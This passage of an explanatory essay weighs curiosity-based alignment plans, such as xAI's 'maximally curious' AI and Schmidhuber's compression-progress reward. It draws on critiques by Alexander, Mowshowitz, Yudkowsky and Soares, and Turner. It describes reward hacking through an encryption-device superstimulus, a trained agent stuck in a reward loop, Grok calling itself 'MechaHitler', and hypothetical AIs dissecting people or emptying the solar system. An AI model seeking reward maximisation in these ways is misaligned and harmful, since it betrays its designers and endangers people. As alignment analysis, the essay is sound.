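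In this plan, the AI itself decides what is worth keeping. Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually ends badly for the flies. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn what it could from them and move on.

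An AI that wanted to study people might not leave them alone. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles and from then on run simulations that need few resources. Someone could answer that a careful scientist wouldn't destroy the only human civilisation available, since it might hold surprises that no simulation would reproduce. That would be a reason to keep some people, or a very good record of them, but not to give them good lives.

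Musk's comparison with asteroids has the same weakness as Schmidhuber's comparison with static. It shows that humanity is more interesting than a few dull alternatives, but a maximally curious AI would choose among everything it could make from the same matter and energy. Alexander asks whether such an AI would still find people more interesting than intelligent lizards after studying people for a thousand years. He also expects most formal definitions of curiosity to have a "superstimulus", something that scores extremely well but that people would find very boring. The encryption device is a superstimulus for compression progress.

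In 2026, Musk put less emphasis on human survival. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk said that he didn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that AI would make up nearly all future intelligence. He still wanted humans "along for the ride". He thought an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity was going, and would therefore help it expand. He also planned to tell xAI's model, Grok, not to forget human consciousness.

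Mowshowitz answers that an AI could most easily know where humanity is going by making sure it goes nowhere. An AI that aims to understand the universe might simplify it. Musk had also argued that robots would be less interesting than people because they are all the same, but Mowshowitz points out that an AI could make them different. The planned reminder to Grok also weakens Musk's case, because it would add a separate instruction about people that curiosity should have made unnecessary.

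Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make two objections to truth-seeking AI in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they intend. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. The second is that even a successful truth-seeking AI would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient means of producing truths.

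The Grok incident involved a written instruction to a language model, so it isn't evidence about what a curiosity reward would do. It does show that a developer's description of an AI's character can be a poor guide to its behaviour. Alexander gives an example closer to training, in which developers reward every action that looks curious, and the AI explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons. The AI might have learned to value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. If it became powerful enough, it could do this most easily by emptying the solar system.

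### Would a trained agent look for the maximum?

The encryption argument describes what would earn the most reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained agents generally won't aim for that. In many learning algorithms, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing and picking up rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but it hasn't practised trying to get the button pressed, so it has no particular reason to seize the button. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their overriding aim.

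On this view, an agent rewarded for compression progress might learn to open boxes, repeat experiments and read, but it would not automatically learn to look for the best source of it. If the agent never came across an encryption device during training, nothing would have strengthened a habit of building one. This makes Yudkowsky's prediction much less certain for such agents.

However, some learning agents do search for reward. Turner's essay mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. He thinks its lessons extend further, but says the type of algorithm may affect what an agent comes to value. Several of the agents that explored best had a world model and trained on imagined sequences to maximise their predicted intrinsic reward. If such an agent's model included the device, the agent could plan a route to it without ever having visited it. Turner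 also makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward by definition. Schmidhuber's 2008 paper uses AIXI as its standard for ideal curious behaviour, so the encryption argument applies fully to the ideal form of the theory.

Even agents that don't plan can find a trap by accident, as the curious agent in Bank Heist did when it fell into a loop of leaving and re-entering the maze. An encryption device is harder to find by accident than a maze exit, but a capable agent with access to computers would encounter encrypted data and keys fairly often.

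Turner's argument also counts against the hope that curiosity will make an AI good. If a reward for compression doesn't make an agent pursue maximum compression, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will love science or find people interesting either.

### Where the specification goes

Choosing an intrinsic reward still means specifying an objective. Schmidhuber acknowledges this when he writes that the learning algorithm can take over "once the goal is formally specified" as a way of calculating curiosity rewards. The designer no longer has to describe a task but must still choose the formula, the sensors and the compressor. If the objective is human empowerment, the designer must also specify whose options matter and how far ahead to look.

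Moving the specification in this way can be worthwhile because the same formula can work in a kitchen or a maze, and nobody has to know the later tasks in advance. Schmidhuber (2008) justifies building in curiosity partly on the grounds that external rewards are often rare, and says the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that others give them. For such a system, the curiosity reward only has to lead to useful learning for a while. If the agent starts to collect encryption keys, a task reward or a person can redirect it. But if curiosity is the only reward the agent will ever have, the formula has to give acceptable results even in situations its designer never imagined.

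Yudkowsky doubts that any simple formula could do this. He compares looking for one to looking for a 1,000-byte program that roughly reproduces the text of *Hamlet*. His *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), published in a volume co-edited by Schmidhuber and Looks, recommends that an AI learn human values in detail. But explicit goals face the same objection. In his other standard example, an AI told to produce smiles covers everything within reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. He warns that a complicated objective learned from people could also be maximized in unforeseen ways.

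If Turner is right, both sides overestimate the importance of the reward formula. A reward would strengthen some habits over others, depending on what the agent happened to do and where it trained. The designer would have to choose the training environment as carefully as the reward. Two agents with the same curiosity formula could learn very different habits if one trained in a laboratory and the other beside an encryption device.

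Musk hoped that curiosity would spare him from choosing a morality for the AI. Alexander replies that Musk would still be choosing its goal, but indirectly and in a way he couldn't reverse. If Musk instead built an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people.
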